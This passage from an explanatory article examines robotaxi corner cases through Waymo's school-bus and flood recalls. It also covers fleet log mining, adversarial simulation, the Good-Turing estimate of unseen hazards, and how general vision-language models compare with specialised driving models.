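7. Keep out of the way of priority vehicles, such as ambulances and buses.
8. Follow police officers, cones and temporary signs.
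9. Avoid water and debris that the car can't cross.
10. Pull in at the kerb for passengers.

A real list would be much longer, because each of these entries includes several others. "Avoid water" includes judging its depth, stopping before it, finding another route and not blocking others in the meantime. A builder can always split an entry further, and it is hard to say when to stop. One practical rule is to split until a tester can mark each entry as a pass or a fail.

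Even so, the team can use a list like this to decide what to train and test, and some omissions will be obvious. If "school bus" is missing, a reviewer who knows American roads will notice within minutes.

### Forty-five pairs and 120 triples

Driving on a street usually requires several skills at once. With *n* skills there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so ten skills give 45 pairs and 120 triples. An eleventh skill adds only one line to the list, but also adds ten pairs and 45 triples. Thirty skills give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

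Most of these combinations are harmless. Obeying a traffic light and pulling in at the kerb, for example, seldom interfere with each other. But someone has to examine each combination to find out, and a solution that works for two situations may fail when a third is added. If an ambulance comes up behind the robotaxi while a school bus is loading children ahead, the car can pull over to the kerb short of the bus. If an ambulance comes up behind while the kerb lane is under water, the car can drive past the water and then pull over. When all three occur together, the water rules out the kerb and the bus rules out driving on, so both solutions fail, although nothing in the scene is new.

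Software testers partly avoid this problem by covering many combinations in a single test. For ten things that are each either present or absent, thirteen well-chosen tests include every possible pattern of any three. The number of tests can therefore grow much more slowly than the number of combinations. This helps less on a road than in a computer program. An ambulance may be ten metres behind or a hundred, so "present or absent" is too coarse a description, and it would be odd to stage a drive with five or six of the ten things happening at once. Someone also has to decide what the car should do in each test.

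Ranking ten skills takes only ten entries and settles every conflict between them, but a fixed order suits only some conflicts. Staying stopped for a school bus should nearly always outrank making room for a city bus. In other conflicts, the right order depends on degree. It is sensible to drive through a puddle to let an ambulance past, but not through half a metre of water, so neither "avoid water" nor "make way" can always rank above the other. A ranking also works only if the software correctly identifies which rules apply at the moment.

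### How familiar streets produce corner cases

The most obvious cause is an object missing from the training data, such as the aeroplane on the road. More data or a model with broader knowledge addresses this fairly directly. Several other causes involve nothing new to the car.

Familiar things can occur in an unusual combination. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Stopping for deep water is correct on its own, but a person filming the scene complained that the car was sitting in the shallowest lane.

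People also improvise, and a car has to work out when to copy them. On the flooded street, following the other drivers through the shallow lane would probably have been right. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a school bus stopped to pick up children and extended its stop arms, and five human drivers passed it. A car that copied them would have broken the law. The rule "do as the others do" was a fair suggestion for handling deliberate interference, but a car can't tell these two situations apart using that rule alone.

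The world changes after the list is complete. A crew may close a lane overnight, leaving the map out of date by morning, or a blocked drain may flood a street that stayed dry in every earlier storm.

The two remaining causes are easy to overlook because they lie in the car's own software. First, two correct rules can conflict, as "stay stopped for the school bus" and "don't hold up priority vehicles" may do. Second, an update that improves one part of the software can change what another part does, so that a scene the car used to handle well becomes a corner case. Waymo had both problems at the same time in the autumn of 2025.

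### The school bus recall

On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car had come out of a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA, it crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left around the bus and drove past the stop arm.

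Waymo's own explanation of the wider problem is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a defect. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, a group in which Waymo includes public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company issued a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. From then on, a failure could unfold like this:

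1. The car detects a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stops or starts to stop.
2. The new prediction software wrongly infers that the car is in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature responds to that inference by moving the car along.
4. The car sets off while the bus is still loading.

The update changed how often the two rules applied together, which a list of skills does not record. Skill lists drawn up in July and October would have been identical, and the older feature had caused no trouble of this kind before the update.

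Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The company reported no collisions. On 2 December its safety board decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, which Waymo filed on 10 December. The recall was a legal filing about software Waymo had already replaced, so no car had to go to a workshop.

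After the correction, Waymo's cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. Waymo also improved how its cars behave around school buses in other ways, which the filing doesn't describe.

Cars still went on passing school buses, but the failure in Austin on 12 January happened differently. According to the US accident investigator's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had acted correctly until it asked for help, but its question suggests that the software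 had not identified the bus and its signals with confidence. This later failure was therefore at least partly one of recognition, and the agent made the error.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had counted came after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. This is weaker evidence against the correction than it seems, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release had been causing trouble for about eight weeks when the correction reached the last car, and roughly 35 school weeks followed. If the count covers that whole time, slightly more than half of the incidents would come after the correction even if the weekly number had fallen by three-quarters. The total is not public,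 as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The later incidents show that "passes stopped school buses" was more than one corner case. The correction may well have removed the conflict with priority vehicles but left other causes of the same mistake.

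### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

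Slowing without stopping is a reasonable response to many things on a fast road, including a shallow puddle, and a sudden stop there could cause a rear-end crash. The filing does not show whether the designers had weighed that risk against the danger of the water, but it does show that the sensors had detected the flood and that the response was wrong.

Waymo began the same day by narrowing the domain instead of teaching the cars to stop. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The company called this an interim remedy, and on 24 April its safety board decided to make the recall formal. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.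 Waymo does not appear to have filed one by early December 2026.

The interim remedy held for a month, until 20 May, when another empty car drove onto a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. Such alerts are only one of the inputs Waymo uses (AJC, 2026). A passenger in Atlanta said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a church car park that was also flooded.

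School buses stop on American streets every school day, and Texas has flash floods most years, so neither hazard was unusual. In both recalls the car detected the bus or the flood, but gave it too little weight or chose too mild a response. Thousands more pictures of school buses would have done little to help a car that had already stopped for one. Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 partly fit this pattern. In Rivers's account, the cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals made a similar mistake to those that set off too early at school buses. For cars that drove into freeway work zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) names wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so recognition still matters. Four recalls from one company are a small sample, and a company learns of failures of priority more easily when the car's logs record that it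 detected the hazard.

Whoever writes the list should add a column recording which other skills may override each skill, and under what conditions. Forty-five pairs are few enough for a team to go through in a week. After every update to prediction or planning, the team should measure how often pairs of rules apply together in recorded drives and compare the results with those from the previous release. This check might have caught the school bus fault before the first citation, because the number of cars whose software classified them as blocking a school bus would presumably have jumped.

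### What narrowing the domain buys and costs

Narrowing where and when cars drive mainly lets a company respond faster. The flood restrictions reached every car on the day of the accident, whereas the school bus correction took eight weeks from the first known event to the last updated car, mostly to notice the problem and find its cause. A company can close a road type without knowing why its cars fail there. When several cars drove into freeway work zones in May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway driving before looking for the causes. A restriction on maps and weather also does not change the driving software, so it is unlikely to cause side effects like those of the August release.

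How much safety it buys depends on how concentrated the danger is. Suppose the excluded conditions account for a share *t* of all trips and a share *h* of the expected harm. The harm per remaining trip is then

(1 − *h*) / (1 − *t*)

times what it was before. If very heavy rain makes up 2% of trips and 30% of the harm, excluding it cuts the harm per trip by about 29%. If the hours when school buses run make up 15% of trips and 20% of the harm, excluding them cuts it by only 6%, and the company gives up its morning customers. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same remedy can be sensible for floods and unattractive for school buses.

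School authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service, which would have narrowed the domain for school buses, but Waymo declined because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request looks reasonable given what happened in Austin the following month. A suspension would have meant losing some rides for a limited time, and the people at risk on those streets were children.

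Narrowing a service can severely disrupt riders' travel. In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*), and trips across those cities became slower or impractical. Its San Antonio service was still closed a month after the car went into the creek. Regulators can cause the same disruption, as California's did with its freeway ban in November.

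Storms are also when many people most want a taxi. On 18 November, Waymo had already cut the number of cars because of the forecast, but it still had to pause the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then, one rider had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times as it met flooded streets. Five days later, the company paused the San Francisco service again, this time before the rain arrived, according to St. Clair's (2026) *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Seven months after the San Antonio accident, keeping cars off the road was still a large part of how Waymo dealt with floods.

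When a robotaxi fleet stops running in heavy rain, some of its riders drive instead, and people misjudge water too. On the morning of the San Francisco flood, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars. So a restriction that makes the fleet safer may do less for the city's safety, or even make the city slightly less safe. Over time, the restriction also deprives engineers of the recordings of heavy rain they need to lift it, unless the company sends out cars with trained drivers on board to collect them.

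Excluding a condition works only if the company can tell in advance where or when it will occur. Freeway locations are fixed, school buses follow a timetable and most storms are forecast, but the Atlanta flood arrived before its advisory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood unrelated to the weather, such as one from a broken water main, and Waymo did not answer. A broken main can flood a 35 mph street on a dry morning, within every limit in the table above, and the car then has to assess the water itself.

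## Finding rare cases and estimating how many remain

If a robotaxi encounters a broken water main on a dry morning, its cameras and lidar record a hazard that nobody had listed. Developers then have to find that moment in recordings of the millions of miles a large fleet drives each week. They also search for rare cases in simulation, and they can use what they find to estimate how many they have missed.

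### Mining the fleet's logs

Nobody can watch all the recordings, so developers use programs that pick out signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a request for remote assistance or a wrong prediction. The 2019 detector that compared a predicted image with the real one was an early example. Disagreement between the software and a human driver is another useful sign. Tesla has proposed "shadow mode testing", which looks for rare events by comparing what the driver did with what the software would have done. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) mentions the method but notes that the literature gives no details.

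The logs record real events, so there is no doubt that such events can happen, but some failures leave no obvious trace. A car that misreads a scene with full confidence and comes to no harm neither brakes hard nor asks for help. Shadow mode also misses cases in which the person and the software make the same mistake, such as driving into water that looks shallow. A reader commenting on *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, suggested that for every Waymo car stuck in floodwater, several had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. Those crossings would have been harmless warnings, but a search for hard braking might well have missed them. The logs also can't include situations that the fleet hasn't yet encountered.

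### Automated review

Waymo has built an AI system called the Critic to judge driving quality. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it examines the millions of road miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It looks for faults ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so it can catch poor driving that set off no alarm.

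Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes how the company responds when the Critic flags poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driving software on them. It then tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases it only after a separate safety decision.

Waymo derives its driving software, simulator and Critic from the same foundation model. It argues that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but the shared model makes the two less independent than this suggests. If that model has never learned what a hand-held stop sign means, the car may drive past one and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Hindsight helps a reviewer mainly when something visibly went wrong. A developer can estimate how many failures the reviewer misses by mixing failures that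 people have labelled into the logs and counting how many it catches.

### The curse of rarity

Even after a dangerous event has been found, a neural network may not learn much from it. Liu and Feng call this difficulty the "curse of rarity".

A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes *n* examples and works out, for each one, the change to the network's settings that would improve the result. Call that change *X*. The program then applies the average,

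(*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose that only a share *ρ* of the examples are dangerous enough to carry information about safety. The ordinary examples add nothing to the average in the long run, but each one adds random noise. If they are about as noisy as the dangerous ones, then

variance using dangerous examples only ≤ *ρ* × variance using all examples.

With *ρ* at one in a million, a program that uses all the data needs at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision. Rare events take a long time to collect, and noise from uneventful driving then obscures them. Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption of equal noise is most plausible early in training, so the factor of a million is more an illustration than a measurement.

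They propose three remedies. Developers can train the network on dangerous events alone, as long as these include near misses, because it also has to learn from crashes the car avoided. They can build systems that reason from ordinary driving to dangerous situations, as people do after fewer than 100 hours of practice. Or they can make dangerous events rarer, for instance with roadside sensors that detect what the car can't see.

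### Adversarial traffic

The Michigan group designed tests around the idea of using only dangerous moments. Crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries from motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2018. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) concluded that a simulator could leave nearly all its traffic alone and change a few moves by a few cars at critical moments.

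Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moves (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*).

1. Simulated cars reproduce ordinary traffic, making each manoeuvre as often as human drivers did in recordings.
2. A network learns when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Its training skips the moments when no crash is near. In a preliminary experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all of them failed to learn.
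3. The car under test drives through the altered traffic, where it crashes far more often than in ordinary traffic.
4. Each crash *x* counts with the weight *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P* is the probability of those manoeuvres in ordinary traffic and *q* their probability in the altered traffic.

If a cut-in happens once in 10,000 opportunities in ordinary traffic but half the time in the test, each resulting crash in the test counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. This weighting corrects for the more frequent cut-ins, so the test can estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic with much less driving.

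On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million tests of 400 metres each in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar on a simulated German roundabout. The team then drove a real Lincoln car around two test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. The team needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million, more than 100,000 times as many.

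The search also produced crashes that few people would have scripted. In one, three cars boxed in the car under test as one cut in from the front right, another changed lanes from behind on the left and the third accelerated on the right.

These speed-ups are real, but the estimate is accurate only for the traffic in the simulator. If a situation has zero probability there, no weighting can include it in the estimate. The 2021 study used recordings from highways in daylight on dry roads, at about 45 to 90 mph. The 2023 work covered moving vehicles and road shapes, and left weather and temporary road changes for future research. A simulator with these limits could leave out police officers, floods and loose mattresses.

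*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the group's later simulator, fills some of these gaps by adding pedestrians, cyclists, weather, faulty traffic signals and roadworks. Each hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a car that comes within 20 metres of another car moving at least 5 metres per second slower may run into it. The simulator can find dangerous combinations that nobody planned, but people specified the hazards that it combines.

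Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, built a similar tool called BreakPoint because brute-force testing would take an infeasible number of runs. The tool's estimate of the truck's risk is higher when evidence is missing, which gives engineers a reason to test situations they have barely explored.

### Closed-loop simulation

The Michigan tests worked because the simulated traffic responded to the car. In a replayed recording, the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. If new software makes the car brake earlier than it did in the recording, the van behind may drive straight through it. In a closed-loop test, the van can brake or swerve, so the test can expose failures the car itself causes, such as a cautious stop that leads to another hazard. Engineers can also ask what would have happened if the car had gone instead of giving way.

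Simulation results depend on how realistically the other drivers behave. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour by another road user may have a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny error in a driver model can matter. A simulator whose drivers all obey the law would never test whether the robotaxi copies people who pass a loading school bus, as several did in Austin.

### Scenes from a world model

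A world model is a neural network that generates a scene and changes it in response to actions. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the model by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and its users, or describing a scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

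The model extends the search to things the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, and a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof. The last resembles the minivan with the loose load. Here, a general model that doesn't run on the vehicle supplies the outside knowledge such a case needs.

Someone still has to request a generated scene. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Adversarial search and random variation have since weakened that objection because they can produce combinations nobody had in mind. Koopman now expects generated scenes to help with some unusual combinations but probably not to be enough.

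Realism is harder to judge. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer scenes, and has made a more efficient version of the model for them. Before the Waymo model appeared, Sun and colleagues wrote that video-generating simulators drift into unrealistic behaviour and impossible physics as a run goes on. Rare scenes are also hard to check because few real recordings of them exist. If no Waymo car has encountered an elephant, nobody can compare the generated lidar echoes with real ones. Waymo's announcement gives examples but no figures on how often failures in generated scenes match failures on the road.

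Simulating a hazard also doesn't mean that the car can handle it. One of the simulated scenes Waymo published in February showed a suburban street under standing floodwater, with floating furniture. The San Antonio accident happened two months later on a faster road with moving water, so the simulated flood may have been too different to be useful practice.

Waymo wrote in 2025 that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when driving on their own. In a 2026 article, it wrote that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. Both statements are probably true, so a developer needs a way to estimate how many cases it has not yet found.

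### Estimating what nobody has seen

Under ISO 21448, the standard for design shortcomings, developers judge whether the risk from unknown dangerous scenes is small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a research review, counts 16 methods the standard suggests for this. A simple statistical one, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only a well-kept log. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh adapted it to machine learning in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), but tested it on wearable-sensor data and hospital records, not on driving.

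Suppose a fleet has logged *n* surprises and engineers have sorted them into types. Let *f*₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. Then

probability that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

If a log contains 1,000 surprises and 300 of them are of types seen only once, the probability that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 30%. The estimate comes from treating each logged surprise as if it had arrived last. It would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 300 of the 1,000.

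The same figure limits what repairs can achieve. If engineers fixed every logged type perfectly and nothing else changed, about 30% of the surprises would remain. A car that had met one surprise every million miles would then meet one about every 3.3 million miles.

The formula doesn't estimate how many types remain, since the missing 30% could consist of 50 fairly common types or 50,000 very rare ones. It also treats all surprises as equally serious. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each type by its consequences, which suits vehicles better because a new kind of flood matters more than a new kind of double parking.

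A related calculation gives the chance that a log of *n* surprises contains none of a particular type. If that type makes up a share *p* of all surprises, the chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 1,000, a log of 1,000 surprises misses the type 37% of the time, and a log of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a more demanding version to calculate how many recorded scenarios are needed to see every category at least once.

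### Why a heavy tail changes the answer

Koopman's 2018 talk compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and its makers test it for a billion miles. The table rows for surprise types seen once and for the Good-Turing estimate follow from his numbers.

| | Few types | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
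| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of types seen | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Types seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every type seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

A company can finish the job by driving and fixing each failure if there are few types of rare case, but the same work makes the car only 1% better if the types form a heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, warns that such a tail could make this approach unworkable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company could afford.

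In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman concludes that companies will never catch every case and should ask whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that level of safety is "easily a decade away", if anyone can reach it.

His arithmetic is right, but nobody has shown which of the two scenarios real roads resemble. The 2018 slide itself has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example also assumes that each repair fixes only one type. If each repair also fixed 50 similar unseen types, with no overlap between repairs, about 1,000 repairs would remove half of the tail and double the distance between surprises. How well a repair carries over to unseen variants therefore matters as much as the length of the tail, and is the main thing a model with broad knowledge might improve.

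Repairs can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from systems that learn the whole task in one network.

### A growing fleet meets more new cases

A company can improve every car and still encounter more new situations each week as its fleet grows. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to bring new problems. The figures below are invented and assume that each car drives 1,000 miles a week.

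| Cars | Surprises per million miles | Surprises a week | Share of a new type | New types a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 20% | 2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the fleet grows a hundredfold. Each car becomes a quarter as likely to meet a surprise on any given mile, and a smaller share of the surprises are new, so new types per mile fall tenfold. The company therefore goes from meeting one new type every five weeks to meeting two a week. To keep the weekly rate steady, it would have to cut new types per mile a hundredfold.

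Waymo was near the middle row in August 2026, when *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) described its Fourth of July in San Francisco. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. As they left, robotaxis blocked junctions and delayed some people for over three hours, and at least two cars drove over exploding fireworks.

A growing list of strange incidents is therefore poor evidence that the cars are getting worse. It does mean more disruption for the city, and some of that disruption was foreseeable, such as on Independence Day. Koopman argues that a Waymo car's failure to handle a road closed by a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area was also foreseeable, because UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has mentioned wildfires since 2020. Developers could find some of these cases before the cars encounter them by reading the standards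 and asking local people about festivals, fires and school runs.

### What can distort the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how engineers sort the log. Filing every event under "unexpected object" leaves one type and an estimate of zero, while treating every event as unique gives 100%. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives a similar example of a database that has full coverage with only two categories, motorway and non-motorway driving. When Pal and colleagues split 14 types of human activity into 44 and then 78 by adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement, the share of types with too little data rose.

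Koopman's stop sign example shows how finely surprises may have to be sorted into types. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign round. Logging both as "person beside stop sign" loses this difference. A sensible rule is to put two surprises in the same type only if one repair would deal with both, and to keep that rule unchanged across releases.

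The formula also assumes that surprises arrive independently, which is often untrue of a fleet running identical software. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on a power cut that darkens every traffic light in a city. If 98% of 1,000 cars cope, 20 are in trouble at once. If the power cut adds 500 entries of one known type to the log of 1,000, the estimate falls from 30% to 20%, although nobody has learned anything about the unseen types. Engineers should therefore count the power cut as one event.

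Old entries also go out of date. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's August 2025 release, which made cars drive on past school buses, added a type of failure that no earlier log could have contained. But a company that discards everything from before the latest release may have too few entries left for a reliable estimate. At ten surprises a week and one release a month, it has about 40 entries, and the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Engineers can rerun the old surprises in closed-loop simulation to see which ones the new software still gets wrong, but this won't reveal failures that the update introduced.

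## Choosing between specialised and general models

Engineers may estimate from a fleet's log that a third of the next surprises will be of types nobody has seen, which they can't fix in advance. How the car handles them depends on what its driving software has learned beyond the logged cases. Builders can choose from four designs, which differ mainly in where that learning comes from and how much of a general model ends up in the car.

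### Four designs and a burning vehicle

In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead while the lane beside it is clear. The autonomous car could drive past, but a sensible driver would keep well back. As with the minivan and its loose load, the danger comes from what the object is and can't be inferred from its position and speed.

When a car built from separate modules for detection, prediction and planning approaches a stopped vehicle that is on fire, the detector outputs "stationary vehicle", the predictor forecasts that it will stay put, and the planner moves the car into a free lane. The planner receives no information about the flames unless the detector has an "on fire" label. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that such hand-made interfaces often fail in rare scenes, and that detection errors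 carry through to later steps. However, faults are easier to trace in a modular system.

An end-to-end network trained only on driving turns camera images directly into a path, so the flames can at least affect the result. But in its training recordings, drivers nearly always passed a stopped vehicle when the lane beside it was free. The network may do the same, brake hard or swerve, and its developers can't predict which. Hu and colleagues describe these networks as black boxes that are fragile in situations their training data barely covers.

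A driving model with borrowed knowledge also only drives, but its developers build part of it from a general model that has processed many pictures and descriptions of burning cars. This works only if the model keeps that knowledge when it is trained to drive. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can lose it, because predicting a car's movements is so different from the tasks the model first learned.

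A general vision-language model can also drive directly, by producing the path itself as text or through a small added output layer. It will probably recognise the fire and could explain why turning back is wise, but it still has to turn that decision into a path in metres and seconds. Gao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general Google model, on a scene where a construction site blocked the lane. The model described the scene roughly but struggled to work out what the car should do at that moment. The test covered one scene and a lightweight model from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

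In research, using a general model to assist a driving system is hard to tell apart from letting it drive, because developers usually fine-tune the general model on driving data in both cases. The useful distinction is whether the general model produces the path or only gives information to the component that does.

### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo borrows knowledge. Its foundation model has a fast part and a slow part, which both feed a decoder.

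1. The sensor fusion encoder handles quick reactions. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into a list of objects with their attributes, plus embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry detail the list leaves out.
2. The driving vision-language model handles meaning. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. It works from camera images.
3. The World Decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, generates paths for the car and supplies signals for checking those paths.

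In Waymo's illustration of a burning vehicle, the encoder detects a stationary object and a free lane. The vision-language model signals that something is wrong, and the decoder can then choose another route or turn the car around. Waymo gives no success rate. The encoder's output presumably arrives first, so the car also needs to behave sensibly, such as by slowing down, until the slower vision-language model has processed the fire.

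Waymo says it does not let a vision-language model drive alone because the model is too slow for real-time control and lacks spatial awareness. The model therefore supplies only "hints", for example about what an officer's hand signals mean at a collision site.

Waymo also rejects the separate modules that the industry started with, such as those for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, because it found them unmaintainable at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models that can learn from the data what matters, though it still calls them specialised. It objects to pure end-to-end networks too, because people can't easily find out how they reach decisions. As a compromise, Waymo trains the whole model as one system but keeps readable objects and map elements inside it. A separate validation layer checks each path, and the car carries a smaller copy of the model.

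Waymo's account is plausible, but the company is describing its own product and doesn't compare the old modules with the new model. Builders who want measurements have to look at published experiments.

### Scoring rare scenes

Ordinary driving data contains too few rare scenes to show whether knowledge learned outside driving helps. To help test this, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 scenes from Waymo's logs. When they applied their method for finding rare scenes to 6.4 million miles of driving, an automated search selected 6,888 miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The search criteria include flooded roads, roadside fires, uniformed people directing traffic and vehicles with open doors.

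A model receives the camera images, the car's recent movement and a simple direction such as "go left", and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A prediction close enough to one of them earns that path's score, *s*. Farther away, the score drops to

*s* / 10^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. At about 25 mph or more, a path may stray one metre sideways after three seconds, and one that strays 1.3 metres gets half the score. The best match of the three counts. No prediction gets less than 4, even if it turns right where every rated path turns left, so the usable scale runs from 4 to 10.

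Waymo ran a public challenge on these scenes in 2025. Xu and colleagues describe six entries in detail.

| Entry | Built on a language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |

A language model won the challenge, but the table doesn't show that its general knowledge was the reason. Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA all use the same family of language models, Qwen2.5, yet their scores differ by up to 0.43, twice Poutine's lead over UniPlan. Their training differed. Each used different data, and Poutine's reinforcement learning (practice in which a program rewards good outputs) used the challenge's own scoring rule as the reward. AutoVLA's reward was closeness to the recorded path, and HMVLM had no reinforcement learning. Waymo's baseline, a version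 of Gemini Flash fine-tuned only on these scenes, finished slightly behind Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network with no language model.

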